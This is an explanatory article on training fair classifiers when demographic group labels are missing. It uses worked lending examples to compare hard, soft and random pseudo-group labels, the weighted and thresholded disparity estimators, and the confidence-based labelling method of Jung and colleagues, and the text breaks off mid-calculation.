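# Fairness constraints with uncertain group labels: relaxing the constraint where group membership is guessed with low confidence

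## What goes wrong when fair training lacks group labels?

Group fairness is a way of judging a classifier by comparing its results across demographic groups. A classifier is a model that sorts people into outcomes such as "approve" and "refuse". A credit model can be accurate overall and still refuse creditworthy people far more often in one group than in another. Fair training methods build this comparison into training, so that the model learns to predict well while keeping the groups' results close together. These methods need a group label for each training example, which records the person's demographic group, such as their sex or ethnicity. Many datasets have that label for only a few people.

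### Measuring the gap between groups

Suppose a lender's model decides on 1,000 applicants from two groups, A and B, and the lender knows who would repay. The counts are invented.

| | Would repay | Approved among them | Would not repay | Approved among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (600 people) | 400 | 320 | 200 | 40 |
| Group B (400 people) | 200 | 130 | 200 | 30 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, regardless of the true outcome. The model approves 360 of 600 people in group A (60%) and 160 of 400 in group B (40%), so the gap is 20 percentage points.

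The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of correct predictions among people with the same true outcome. Suppose a lending model correctly approves 80% of group A and 65% of group B among applicants who would repay, a gap of 15 points. Among those who would not repay, it correctly refuses 80% of group A and 85% of group B, a gap of 5 points. Some authors count only the first gap, the one for the favourable outcome. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (Jung, Chun and Moon, 2021) computes the gap for every outcome and reports both the largest and the average, here 15 and 10 points.

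The equalized odds gap is the difference between the two groups in true positive rates (80% against 65%) and in false positive rates (20% against 15%). When there are only two outcomes, measuring the equal opportunity gap for both outcomes gives the same information, because a group's false positive rate is one minus its rate of correct refusals.

These measures can conflict. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would have no equal opportunity gap, but it would approve 67% of group A and 50% of group B, a demographic parity gap of 17 points.

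### The fairness penalty and its price

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise a loss L(θ), a number that grows with the model's prediction errors. Fair training adds a fairness penalty, a term that makes disparity costly:

L(θ) + λ · G(θ)

Here G(θ) is one of the gaps, and λ is a number the developer picks to set how heavily that gap is penalised. Other methods minimise L(θ) subject to a limit, G(θ) ≤ ε, and lowering the limit works much like raising λ. A raw gap is awkward to optimise because it jumps whenever a single decision flips. In practice, developers replace it with something smoother, such as the difference between the groups' average scores. Adversarial methods instead train a second model to predict people's groups from the first model's output, and adjust the first model until those predictions fail.

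Training might have a choice of two models, one with a 22% error rate and a gap of 15 points, the other with a 24% error rate and a gap of 5. At λ = 0.1, their totals (error plus λ times the gap) are 0.235 and 0.245, so training picks the more accurate model. At λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.295 and 0.265, so it picks the fairer one. Sweeping λ traces a trade-off curve, the set of accuracy and disparity pairs that a method can reach. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, judge methods by this curve, preferring those with higher accuracy and lower disparity at the same λ.

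Raising λ usually lowers accuracy because training without a penalty already picks the model with the lowest loss it can find, and any other model can at best match it. How far accuracy falls depends on the gap. To bring the perfect lending model's demographic parity gap to zero, the lender would have to make at least 67 wrong decisions per 1,000, and it could keep to that minimum by approving 67 people in group B who will not repay. A perfect model can satisfy equal opportunity without such errors, but a real one cannot. To lift group B's approval rate among good payers from 65% to 80%, the lender must accept lower scores in that group, which also means approving more bad payers. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes the same drop in accuracy in terms of the data. Its method removes the part of each predictor that group membership explains,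 along with whatever that part contributed to the prediction.

Fair training usually lowers accuracy, but it can also raise it. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs on which models predict age class, Jung and colleagues found that a fair training method with full group labels raised accuracy from 80.3% to 83.5% and cut the largest equal opportunity gap from 39 points to 25. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from their test set, which holds equal numbers from every ethnic group and age class. Better predictions for a badly served group therefore count for more than they would in a population where that group is small.

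Whichever gap the developer chooses, G(θ) consists of averages taken within groups. Without group labels there is nothing to average over.

### Why group labels are missing

The correction methods in the standard fairness toolkits (IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool) all need recorded group labels, according to *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025), a study from Georgetown University. The study notes that such records are patchy. Facebook, for example, required a gender and a birth date to open an account, while LinkedIn required neither.

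Group labels may be missing because collecting them costs money or because people decline to give them. A table of loan applications may have a column for sex, but a collection of photographs does not, so somebody has to pay annotators to label each image. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of the field by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), mentions people who leave out their gender in health surveys because they think it irrelevant or private, and job applicants who withhold it for fear of discrimination in occupations dominated by the other sex. People who expect discrimination are unlikely to be a random sample of their group, so the few labels that remain may not represent the group.

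The third reason is the law, which changed in 2026. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data that reveal ethnicity, religion and similar traits. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted in July, allows an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Providers of high-risk AI systems may process such data where strictly necessary, provided that other data (including synthetic or anonymised data) would not suffice, that no other party gets access, and that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Other providers, and organisations that deploy AI systems, may also do so to address biases that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, though the article does not oblige them to. The Commission had asked only for "necessity", but Parliament and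 Council made the test stricter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 4a makes no separate provision for inferred labels. US rules differ by sector. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, lenders may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*), with exceptions that include mortgage monitoring and self-tests in which applicants may decline to answer. Since 21 July 2026 the regulation also no longer recognises disparate impact, or discrimination by effect without intent, so lenders have less reason to measure gaps. Courts may not accept this reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). New York City forbids employers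 to use inferred demographic data in the mandatory bias audits of hiring tools, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's consumer and worker protection department that does not address training. Colorado's insurance regulator, by contrast, issued a 2023 draft that would have had insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) objected to the error rate of such estimates, and the state has still not adopted testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

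### Guessing the group

A developer who has group labels for some people can use them to train a group classifier, an auxiliary model that predicts group membership from a person's other features. For a person with features x, it returns a group probability, p(x), that the person belongs to a given group. The pseudo-group label is the group with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence. With two groups, someone with p(x) = 0.93 for group A gets the label A with confidence 0.93. Someone with p(x) = 0.45 for group A gets the label B with confidence 0.55, barely above chance. Once the developer has written both labels into the dataset, this difference in confidence is no longer visible.

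Pseudo-labelling comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a small labelled dataset and a large unlabelled one. There, the guessed label is what the model should learn to predict. In fair training, it instead sorts people into the groups whose averages the penalty compares, and Jung and colleagues warn that errors in the guessed labels carry over into the fair training method. Predicting group membership accurately therefore does not guarantee a good estimate of the gap between groups.

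Group classifiers can be quite accurate. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a paper on models that write reports from chest X-rays, recovers patients' sex from the image in about 95 to 98% of cases and their race in about 89%. In American lending and insurance, the usual tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census data on surnames and places of residence to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each race. It makes systematic errors, and the Georgetown study gives the example of people who change their surname after an interracial marriage. Developers can also assign groups without a trained classifier. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), a paper on compressing large training sets into small synthetic ones, clusters similar examples and gives every unlabelled member of a cluster the same pseudo-group label.

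### Three simple responses

The most cautious approach is to train only on the examples with a recorded group label and discard the rest. The penalty then relies only on genuine labels, but the model loses most of what it could have learned about the task. If a tenth of the UTKFace training images carry group labels, about 2,100 remain, or some 170 for each combination of ethnic group and age class. The gap also becomes hard to measure. A tenth of the lender's file would contain around 40 good payers from group A and 20 from group B, and with so few people the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points. Much of what the penalty corrected would be noise. When Jung and colleagues tried this on UTKFace with a tenth of the labels, the model was less fair than one trained on all the images with no fairness penalty.

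Trusting every pseudo-group label keeps all the data but mixes the groups. Take the lender's good payers again, and suppose the group classifier mislabels one in five people in each group. If its mistakes are random, the approval rates come out at 78% for supposed members of A and 70% for supposed members of B, so a true gap of 15 points looks like 8. But the group classifier and the lending model use the same features, so their behaviour is likely to be linked. Suppose the mislabelled members of B are those who most resemble A, and the lending model approves 90% of them but only half of the mislabelled members of A. The overall approval rates and the group classifier's error rate are unchanged, but the gap now looks like 32 points. The fairness penalty is too weak when the mistakes are random, while in the linked case it reduces accuracy to close a gap that is largely an artefact of the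 labels.

Awasthi and colleagues (2021), summarised in the Georgetown study, built several group classifiers with accuracies between 82 and 85%. They found that the classifiers could differ in how well they measured a gap, depending on which people they misclassified. Even random errors do damage if there are enough of them. *FairSplit* (2026) tested a fair training method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, after randomly flipping some of the group labels. The method kept most of its benefit when 10% of the labels were wrong, but lost all of it when 30% were wrong.

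Pseudo-group labels can still help. The Georgetown study found that reasonably accurate ones gave fairer models than no correction, and Kenfack and colleagues agree, though they note that the trade-off curve is worse than with true group labels. The quality of the guess also depends on how many labels were known at the start. In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, accuracy fell and the equalized odds gap widened as known labels became scarcer, especially when they covered less than a quarter of the data.

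The remaining option is to ignore the group classifier and give every unlabelled person a random group label, drawn from the group shares among people with the same true outcome. Two thirds of the lender's good payers belong to group A, so an unlabelled good payer would get the label A with probability two thirds. The model can then learn the main task from all the data. But two randomly composed groups have the same approval rate on average, even if the real groups' rates differ. If a tenth of the good payers have true labels and the others get random ones, the 15-point gap appears to be only 1.5 points. Jung and colleagues conclude that giving every unlabelled person a random label amounts to computing the fairness penalty on the labelled people alone. Multiplying λ by ten would restore the penalty's strength, but it would still depend on the same 60 good payers and be just as noisy.

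*FairSplit* shows how this affects a model by removing some group labels and counting the people who lost them only in the main loss. Training without any fairness method gave a demographic parity gap of 52.8 points. The fair method reduced the gap to 21.8 points with 10% of the labels missing, but only to 46.5 with 70% missing. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 84.4% over the same range, as one would expect when the fairness penalty weakens.

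A group classifier predicts some people's groups with near certainty and others' with little confidence, so a developer doesn't have to accept all of its guesses or reject them all. The developer can apply the fairness penalty in full to people whose group is recorded or confidently predicted, and relax it for people whose predicted group is doubtful.

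## How much does one uncertain label change the measured disparity?

Whether a developer can safely relax the fairness penalty for a person whose group is uncertain depends on how much that person contributes to the measured gap. A single wrong label changes the gap very little. The lender approves 60% of its 600 applicants in group A and 40% of its 400 in group B, a demographic parity gap of 20 points. If one approved member of B is labeled A, the measured gap rises to 20.2 points. If a hundred members of B are labeled A and their approval rate matches group B's (40 approved, 60 refused), the measured gap falls to 17 points. If all hundred were approved, it rises to 46.

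### Each person's influence on the gap

Let f(x) be the decision on a person with features x, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Group A makes up a share π of the population, and p(x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to it. The classifier sees only x, so it treats members of A and B who have the same features alike. Weighting each decision by the probability of membership therefore gives each group's approval rate:

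approval rate in A = E[f(x) · p(x)] / π

approval rate in B = E[f(x) · (1 − p(x))] / (1 − π)

Here E stands for the average over the whole population. Subtracting B's rate from A's and putting both over a common denominator leaves p(1 − π) − (1 − p)π on top, which is simply p − π:

gap = E[f(x) · (p(x) − π) / (π(1 − π))]

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) gives the same result in the form p(x)/π − (1 − p(x))/(1 − π).

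A person's influence is the factor that multiplies f(x). In a population of n people, approving someone instead of refusing them moves the gap by their influence divided by n. For a person whose group is certain, p(x) is 1 or 0 and the influence is 1/π or −1/(1 − π). In the lender's file, an approval in group A adds 1/600 to the gap and an approval in group B subtracts 1/400, which matches a direct count.

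The influence is zero when p(x) equals the group share π. People whose features give p(x) = π belong to the two groups in the same proportions as everyone else, so approving them raises both approval rates equally. The pseudo-group label instead flips at one half, which equals π only when the groups are the same size.

The distance between p(x) and π also determines how a fairness penalty should treat each person. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, give the rule that best trades accuracy against the demographic parity gap when the classifier cannot see the group. If both kinds of error cost the same, the lender should approve applicants whose probability of repaying exceeds

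0.5 + t · (p(x) − π)

where t grows with the strength of the penalty and A is the group with the higher approval rate. With π = 0.6 and t = 0.3, the bar is 0.59 for someone with p(x) = 0.9 and 0.47 for someone with p(x) = 0.5. For someone with p(x) = 0.6 it stays at 0.50, so the penalty does not change the decision.

### The equal opportunity version

For the equal opportunity gap, every quantity refers only to people with the same true outcome. Among applicants who would repay,

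gap = E[f(x) · (p₁(x) − π₁) / (π₁(1 − π₁)) | would repay]

where π₁ is group A's share of the good payers and p₁(x) is the probability that a good payer with features x belongs to A.

A group classifier trained on all applicants returns p(x) instead of p₁(x), and using the wrong probability can reverse the sign of a person's influence. Two thirds of the lender's good payers belong to A. Suppose that 60% of the applicants with certain features belong to A, and that 80% of them would repay, compared with 50% of the B applicants with the same features. A good payer with these features then belongs to A with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.20), or 0.71, which gives an influence of +0.18. Using 0.60 instead of 0.71 gives an influence of −0.30. The developer can avoid this error by training the group classifier separately on each outcome class, or by adding the true outcome to its inputs.

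### What each kind of label does to the influence

A pseudo-group label, or hard label, sets p(x) in the formula to 1 or 0. A random group label sets it to 1 with probability π and to 0 otherwise, so the label's average is π and the average influence is zero whatever the person's features. A soft group label leaves p(x) unchanged.

| Group share π | p(x) | True influence | Hard label | Random label (average) | Soft label |
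|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.6 | −2 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.625 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.625 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.875 | 5 | 0 | 1.875 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.375 | 5 | 0 | 4.375 |

The table assigns ties to group A and divides by the true group share. In practice, a developer using hard labels would divide by the share of people who received each label. If few people have p(x) above one half, that share falls below π, and each person given the label affects the measured disparity even more.

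When the groups are equal in size, a person with p(x) = 0.5 has no influence on the gap. A random label reproduces this on average, while a hard label gives the person the full weight of a known group member. When group A is a minority of 20%, the same p(x) = 0.5 is strong evidence of membership, since the person is 2.5 times as likely as average to belong to A. The person's true influence is then 1.875, which a hard label overstates by 3.125 and a random label misses entirely.

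The hard label does worst at p(x) = 0.4. A person with this value is twice as likely as average to belong to the minority, so approving them should raise the minority's measured approval rate relative to the majority's. The hard label counts them in the majority, so approving them instead lowers the minority's relative rate by the amount it should have raised it. For people with p(x) = 0.9, a hard label gives nearly the right influence, while a random label discards most of the information.

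Soft labels match the true influence in every row, but only if p(x) is the correct probability given everything that f uses. People with identical x all get the same decision f(x), so the average of decision times membership among them is f(x) · p(x). That step fails if f uses information that the group classifier lacks. Suppose the lending model uses address and income, and the group classifier uses only address. Neighbours then have the same group probability but may get different decisions. If the approved neighbours are more often members of A, the soft labels count some of A's approvals as B's.

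### Two estimators for inferred race

American lenders and regulators had to work with uncertain group labels before the developers of fair classifiers did. Regulators used estimates of race from surnames and addresses to support a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company. Critics objected that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities, but nobody knew why. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) worked out the bias of two ways of measuring the demographic parity gap.

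The thresholded estimator uses hard labels. It assigns a person to a group if their probability of belonging to that group exceeds a confidence threshold τ, excludes everyone not assigned to either group, and compares the two groups' approval rates.

The weighted estimator, which Chen and colleagues proposed, uses soft labels. Everyone counts towards both groups in proportion to their group probability:

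approval rate in A = Σ pᵢ fᵢ / Σ pᵢ

approval rate in B = Σ (1 − pᵢ) fᵢ / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses this method in practice to compute group averages on encrypted data. This works because the sums require only an encryption scheme that permits addition.

**Bias of the weighted estimator.** Let z be the information that the group classifier sees, which may be less than the lender uses. With unlimited data,

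measured gap − true gap = −E[Cov(f, A | z)] / (π(1 − π))

The covariance measures how decisions vary with membership of A among people who share the same z. Chen and colleagues state the bias for each group's rate, and subtracting one bias from the other gives this formula. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) proves it for a wide class of gaps, including equal opportunity. The weighted estimator in effect gives both groups the same approval rate at each value of z, so it misses any difference between neighbours. It understates the gap if lenders favour members of A over B neighbours with the same z, and overstates a gap in A's favour if they favour the B neighbours.

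**Bias of the thresholded estimator.** This has two sources in each group. For group A, let e be the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and let m be the share of A's members who do not receive the label A. Let Δ₁ be the approval rate of the wrongly included people minus that of the correctly labelled members, and let Δ₂ be the approval rate of the missed members minus that of the correctly labelled ones. Then

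measured rate − true rate = e · Δ₁ − m · Δ₂

Chen and colleagues use an equivalent formula with three coefficients. Group A's measured rate is the rate of its correctly labelled members plus e · Δ₁, and its true rate is that rate plus m · Δ₂. Group B's rates follow the same form, and the bias in the gap is A's bias minus B's.

If labelling mistakes are random within each group, Δ₂ is zero and the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two values of e. In the earlier example, where the group classifier mislabelled one good payer in five, e is 1/9 for group A and 1/3 for group B. The multiplier is therefore 5/9, which is why a gap of 15 points was measured as about 8.

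A classifier that predicts group membership from address makes systematic mistakes. The members of a favoured group whom it misses tend to live in poorer areas, where the other group predominates, and lenders approve them less often. The missed members of the disfavoured group tend to live in richer areas and get approved more often. Leaving both sets of people out, or putting them in the wrong group, makes the groups look further apart than they are.

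Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two neighbourhoods and 100 people from each group. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 members of A and 30 of B, and the low-income one has the reverse. With τ = 0.5, the thresholded estimator labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood A and everyone in the low-income one B. The first two policies in the table come from Chen and colleagues, and the last swaps the groups' approval rates within each neighbourhood. Gaps are in percentage points.

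| Who gets approved | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the high-income area, nobody in the low-income area | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| High-income area: 70% of A, 80% of B. Low-income area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| High-income area: 80% of A, 70% of B. Low-income area: 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The weighted estimator is exact when the lender's decision depends only on neighbourhood, because the group classifier then uses the same information as the lender. It is too high when members of B do better than their neighbours in A, and too low when members of A do better. The thresholded estimator is far too high in all three cases, because the difference between the neighbourhoods is larger than the differences within them.

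### What happened on real lending data

Mortgage lenders do record applicants' race, so Chen and colleagues could compare both estimators with the truth on about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records contain no surnames, so the researchers inferred race from location alone, giving each applicant the racial make-up of their census tract. In one tract in Autauga County, Alabama, every applicant counted as 86% white, 10% black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander.

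The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps in approval rates between white and black applicants and between white and Hispanic applicants. Its estimated approval rate was about right for white applicants but too low for black and Hispanic applicants. The black and Hispanic applicants it identified lived in tracts where their own group predominated, and lenders approved them less often than black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere.

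Raising the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement, and the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%. The labelled groups contained fewer misclassified applicants but were less representative, a problem that could affect any method that trusts only confident pseudo-group labels. Chen and colleagues do not recommend a low threshold either. The estimate at 0.5 was closer to the truth partly because two errors offset each other. White applicants did better than their black and Hispanic neighbours, which lowered the measured gap, while segregation raised it. These errors may not offset each other in another dataset.

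The weighted estimator understated the same gaps. Most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their black or Hispanic neighbours, and the estimator cannot detect that difference. Its estimates were only slightly too low for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who were less segregated and closer to white applicants in income. The thresholded estimator could err in either direction for this group.

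*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, a later study of small-business lending, found that errors in inferred race reduced the measured racial disparity in approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) reports that the study's weighted estimate was 1.4 points when race probabilities came from surnames and addresses, and 2.3 points when they came from photographs. Race was still inferred from the photographs, so the true understatement may differ.

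North Carolina's voter file allows a cleaner test because voters report their own race. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) measured the difference between the shares of black and white voters registered as Democrats. The most popular existing estimator gave 24.1 percentage points, but the true figure was 54.6. Race is strongly related to party even among people with similar surnames and addresses, so the covariance term is large.

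Work published since Chen and colleagues' paper shows that hard labels can either understate or overstate a disparity. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) show that each measured group effect becomes a mixture of the true effects, which pulls the estimates towards the majority group. But when they linked North Carolina voters to local car-insurance premiums, the labelling errors also varied with the area's racial composition and wealth, so the measured disparity could be smaller or larger than the one based on self-reported race.

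### Can the bias be corrected?

The covariance that biases the weighted estimator depends on the true group, so it cannot be estimated from group probabilities alone. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) calculated the full range of gaps compatible with the available information. They used 14,903 mortgage applications and inferred race from county, income or both. The ranges contained the true gaps but were so wide that they also included zero.

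A narrower answer requires an assumption or some true labels. McCartan and colleagues assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded traits. Because surname still changes the group probability, they can estimate the gap from how the outcome varies with surname. This raised their estimate for North Carolina from 24.1 points to 48.5. Fisher and colleagues use a related regression, with probabilities based on surnames alone and adjusted for income. On partly simulated Los Angeles mortgage data from 2023, its typical error in the ratio of black to white approval rates was 2.2 points, compared with 10.6 for the standard weighted estimator. The assumption would fail if lenders discriminated by name.

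Elzayn and colleagues use a small set of true group labels instead. They pair the weighted estimator with a linear one, the slope of a regression of decisions on group probabilities. The linear estimator's bias depends on a different covariance, the one between decisions and group probabilities among people of the same true group. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The labelled people are used to check whether they are. On voter data, the resulting bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods, but they can still be loose. In the last of the three neighbourhood policies, the bounds run from 22 points to the linear estimate of 135, which is impossible because a gap can't exceed 100 points.

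Unlike these auditors, developers of fair classifiers can give the group classifier every feature that f uses, which eliminates the covariance. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by simulating loan approvals that depended only on income and inferring race from income as well. The weighted estimator recovered the true gap.

Errors in the group probabilities can still distort the measured gap. Suppose group A's share is 20%, the model approves half of all applicants, and the probabilities of belonging to group A are 0.02 too high for approved people and 0.02 too low for refused ones. The average probability still matches the group's share, but the measured gap is off by 0.5 × 0.02/0.16, or about 6 percentage points.

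## What happens when uncertain people get random group labels?

Giving a random label to everyone without a recorded group discards the group classifier's good guesses along with its bad ones. To keep the good ones, Jung and colleagues designed Confidence-based Group Label assignment (CGL), which uses the classifier's guess as a pseudo-group label when its confidence exceeds a threshold τ and draws a random group label otherwise.

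### The algorithm

CGL needs a dataset in which everyone has a recorded outcome and some people also have a recorded group. It has five steps.

1. Split the people with recorded groups into a training part (80%) and a validation part (20%).
2. Train the group classifier on the training part.
3. Choose τ on the validation part, so that it separates the group classifier's right predictions from its wrong ones as well as possible.
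4. Go through the people without a recorded group. If the confidence exceeds τ, keep the predicted group. Otherwise, draw a group from P(A|Y), the group shares among labelled people with the same true outcome.
5. Run an existing fair training method on everybody, treating the assigned groups as if they were recorded.

The third step leaves less data for training CGL's group classifier. In their published code, *Official Pytorch implementation of Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, Jung, Chun and Moon (2022) train it on four fifths of the labelled people, but train the group classifier for ordinary pseudo-labelling on all of them.

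CGL counts every person in the main loss with their true outcome, even when their group is uncertain. Some other methods discard uncertain examples. Jung and colleagues tested one of these, a semi-supervised method called UPS, and it lost accuracy, especially when few people had group labels.

Label Bias Correction (LBC), one of the fair training methods that Jung and colleagues combined with CGL, reweights the training examples in the main loss until the groups' results agree, rather than adding a separate penalty. It comes from *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019). Each example's weight depends on its group label, so a person with a randomly drawn label still counts in training, but the draw can raise or lower how much.

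This example applies the algorithm to six invented applicants from the lender's file. The lender knows the group of a tenth of its applicants. Among those who would repay, 40 belong to A and 20 to B, so a good payer whose group is uncertain gets the label A with probability 2/3. Among those who would not repay, 20 belong to each group, so the probability is 1/2. The threshold τ is 0.8.

| Applicant | Would repay? | p(x) for group A | Prediction and confidence | What CGL does | Label used |
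|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | A, 0.95 | Keeps the prediction | A |
| 2 | Yes | 0.08 | B, 0.92 | Keeps the prediction | B |
| 3 | Yes | 0.62 | A, 0.62 | Draws, A with probability 2/3 | B |
| 4 | Yes | 0.25 | B, 0.75 | Draws, A with probability 2/3 | A |
| 5 | No | 0.70 | A, 0.70 | Draws, A with probability 1/2 | A |
| 6 | No | 0.12 | B, 0.88 | Keeps the prediction | B |

Applicants 3 and 4 get the opposite of their predicted groups, and applicant 5 keeps the predicted group by chance. The lender has to draw using the group shares within the outcome class. If the lender drew with group A's share of all applicants, 60%, applicants 3 and 4 would have an average influence of −0.3 on the equal opportunity gap instead of zero.

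The random draws make the group labels less accurate. On UTKFace with a tenth of the labels, they lowered the share of correct group labels from 77.7% to 75.2%. The argument for random labels is that they distort the measured gap less than hard labels do.

### When a random label is closer to the truth

The first of two propositions in Jung and colleagues' paper compares how much a person influences the measured gap under each kind of label. Among people with the same true outcome, let π be group A's share, and let p be the probability that a person with given features belongs to A. That person's true influence is (p − π)/(π(1 − π)).

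Suppose first that p is at least one half. The hard label is then A, with an influence of 1/π, while a random label has an average influence of zero. Their distances from the truth are:

hard label: 1/π − (p − π)/(π(1 − π)) = (1 − p)/(π(1 − π))

random label: |p − π|/(π(1 − π))

The denominators are the same, so the random label is closer whenever |p − π| < 1 − p. If p is no larger than π, this always holds, because π − p is less than 1 − p. If p is larger than π, the condition becomes 2p < 1 + π, or

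p < (1 + π)/2

Jung and colleagues give this value for τ. A hard label in effect moves the person's probability from p to 1, and a random label moves it from p to π. The bound is the midpoint between π and 1.

For p below one half, the paper says only that the proof is the same. The hard label is now B, which moves the probability to 0 and misses the true influence by p/(π(1 − π)). The random label is closer when |p − π| < p, which means p > π/2. Putting both halves together, random labels beat hard ones when

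π/2 < p < (1 + π)/2

| Group A's share π | Random labels are closer when p lies between |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 and 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 and 0.90 |

The range is always half a unit wide, but its centre depends on π. With two groups, confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so CGL randomises everyone with p between 1 − τ and τ, a range centred on one half whatever τ is. The two ranges can coincide only when the groups are the same size.

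For a minority of 20%, the bound gives τ = 0.6, and CGL assigns random labels to people with p between 0.4 and 0.6. People between 0.1 and 0.4 keep the label B, though a random label would be closer for them too. At p = 0.3, the true influence is 0.625 and the hard label gives −1.25. Raising τ to 0.9 would randomise these people, but also those between 0.6 and 0.9, for whom the hard label is closer. At p = 0.8, the true influence is 3.75 and the hard label gives 5.

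If A is the majority, the published bound is too high. A share of 0.8 gives τ = 0.9, so CGL would also randomise people with p between 0.1 and 0.4, for whom hard labels are closer to the true influence. The proposition still holds because it requires only that some suitable τ exist, but the π in the bound has to be the smaller group's share. Among the lender's good payers that share is 1/3, so the bound is 2/3, not the 0.8 used in the example. Applicant 4, with a confidence of 0.75, should therefore have kept the label B. The true influence is −1.9, and the hard label's −3 is closer to it than the random label's average of zero.

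The lender could solve the problem by keeping the label A only when p exceeds 0.83 and the label B only when p is below 0.33.

### What the proof leaves out

Both lines of the comparison divide by the true group share π, but a training program divides by the share of people who received each label. Suppose again that A is a minority of 20%, but only 10% of people have p above one half. A hard label A then has an influence of 1/0.1 = 10 instead of 5. For someone with p = 0.7, the true influence is 3.1. By the proof's values, the hard label is better for this person, because 5 is closer to 3.1 than 0 is. But the actual value of 10 is further from 3.1 than 0 is, so the bound is too low here.

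The proposition also assumes that the probability of group membership is correct given both features and outcome. For simplicity, CGL trains a single group classifier on features alone and applies it to every outcome class. The proposition assumes two groups, but UTKFace has four in these experiments.

A more basic limit is that the comparison concerns one person at a time, and errors can offset each other when the influences are added up. Take two groups of equal size, and suppose the model approves four people with p = 0.7 and three with p = 0.4. For each of the seven, a random label is closer to the truth. Their true influences add up to 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.4 = 2. Hard labels give the same total, 4 × 2 − 3 × 2 = 2, while random labels give 0 on average. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish an inequality for the whole gap.

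A random label gives someone with p = 0.5 zero influence only on average, because each draw puts them wholly in one group. With equal groups, their influence after a draw is 2 or −2, which is as far from the true value of zero as the hard label's 2. Random labels help only when there are many such people. If a thousand people have p = 0.51, hard labels put all of them in group A, while random draws put about 500 in each group.

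An experiment on UTKFace supports the idea that random mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. Jung and colleagues replaced the group classifier's wrong predictions, which can only be identified using the true labels, with groups drawn at random. The resulting models were much fairer than those trained on the original pseudo-group labels, and CGL came close to them. Part of the improvement may come from corrected labels, since a uniform draw among four groups restores the true label a quarter of the time.

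### Why random labels cancel out of the gap

The second proposition proves that people with random labels drop out of the fairness constraint. The proof takes one substitution. Write the gap among people with the same outcome as a sum over everyone the model approves, with each person contributing in proportion to

P(A | x, y)/P(A | y) − P(B | x, y)/P(B | y)

The sum can be split into terms for certain people and terms for uncertain people. For uncertain people, the random draw replaces P(A | x, y) with P(A | y) and P(B | x, y) with P(B | y). Both fractions become 1, so their difference is zero and only the certain people's terms remain. The same argument works for any number of groups, because every group's fraction becomes 1.

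Cancelling out is not quite the same as leaving people out. Suppose that half of the lender's 600 good payers are certain, 200 from A and 100 from B, with approval rates of 80% and 65%. CGL labels the other 300 at random, about 200 as A and 100 as B. If the lender approves half of these 300, the measured rates are

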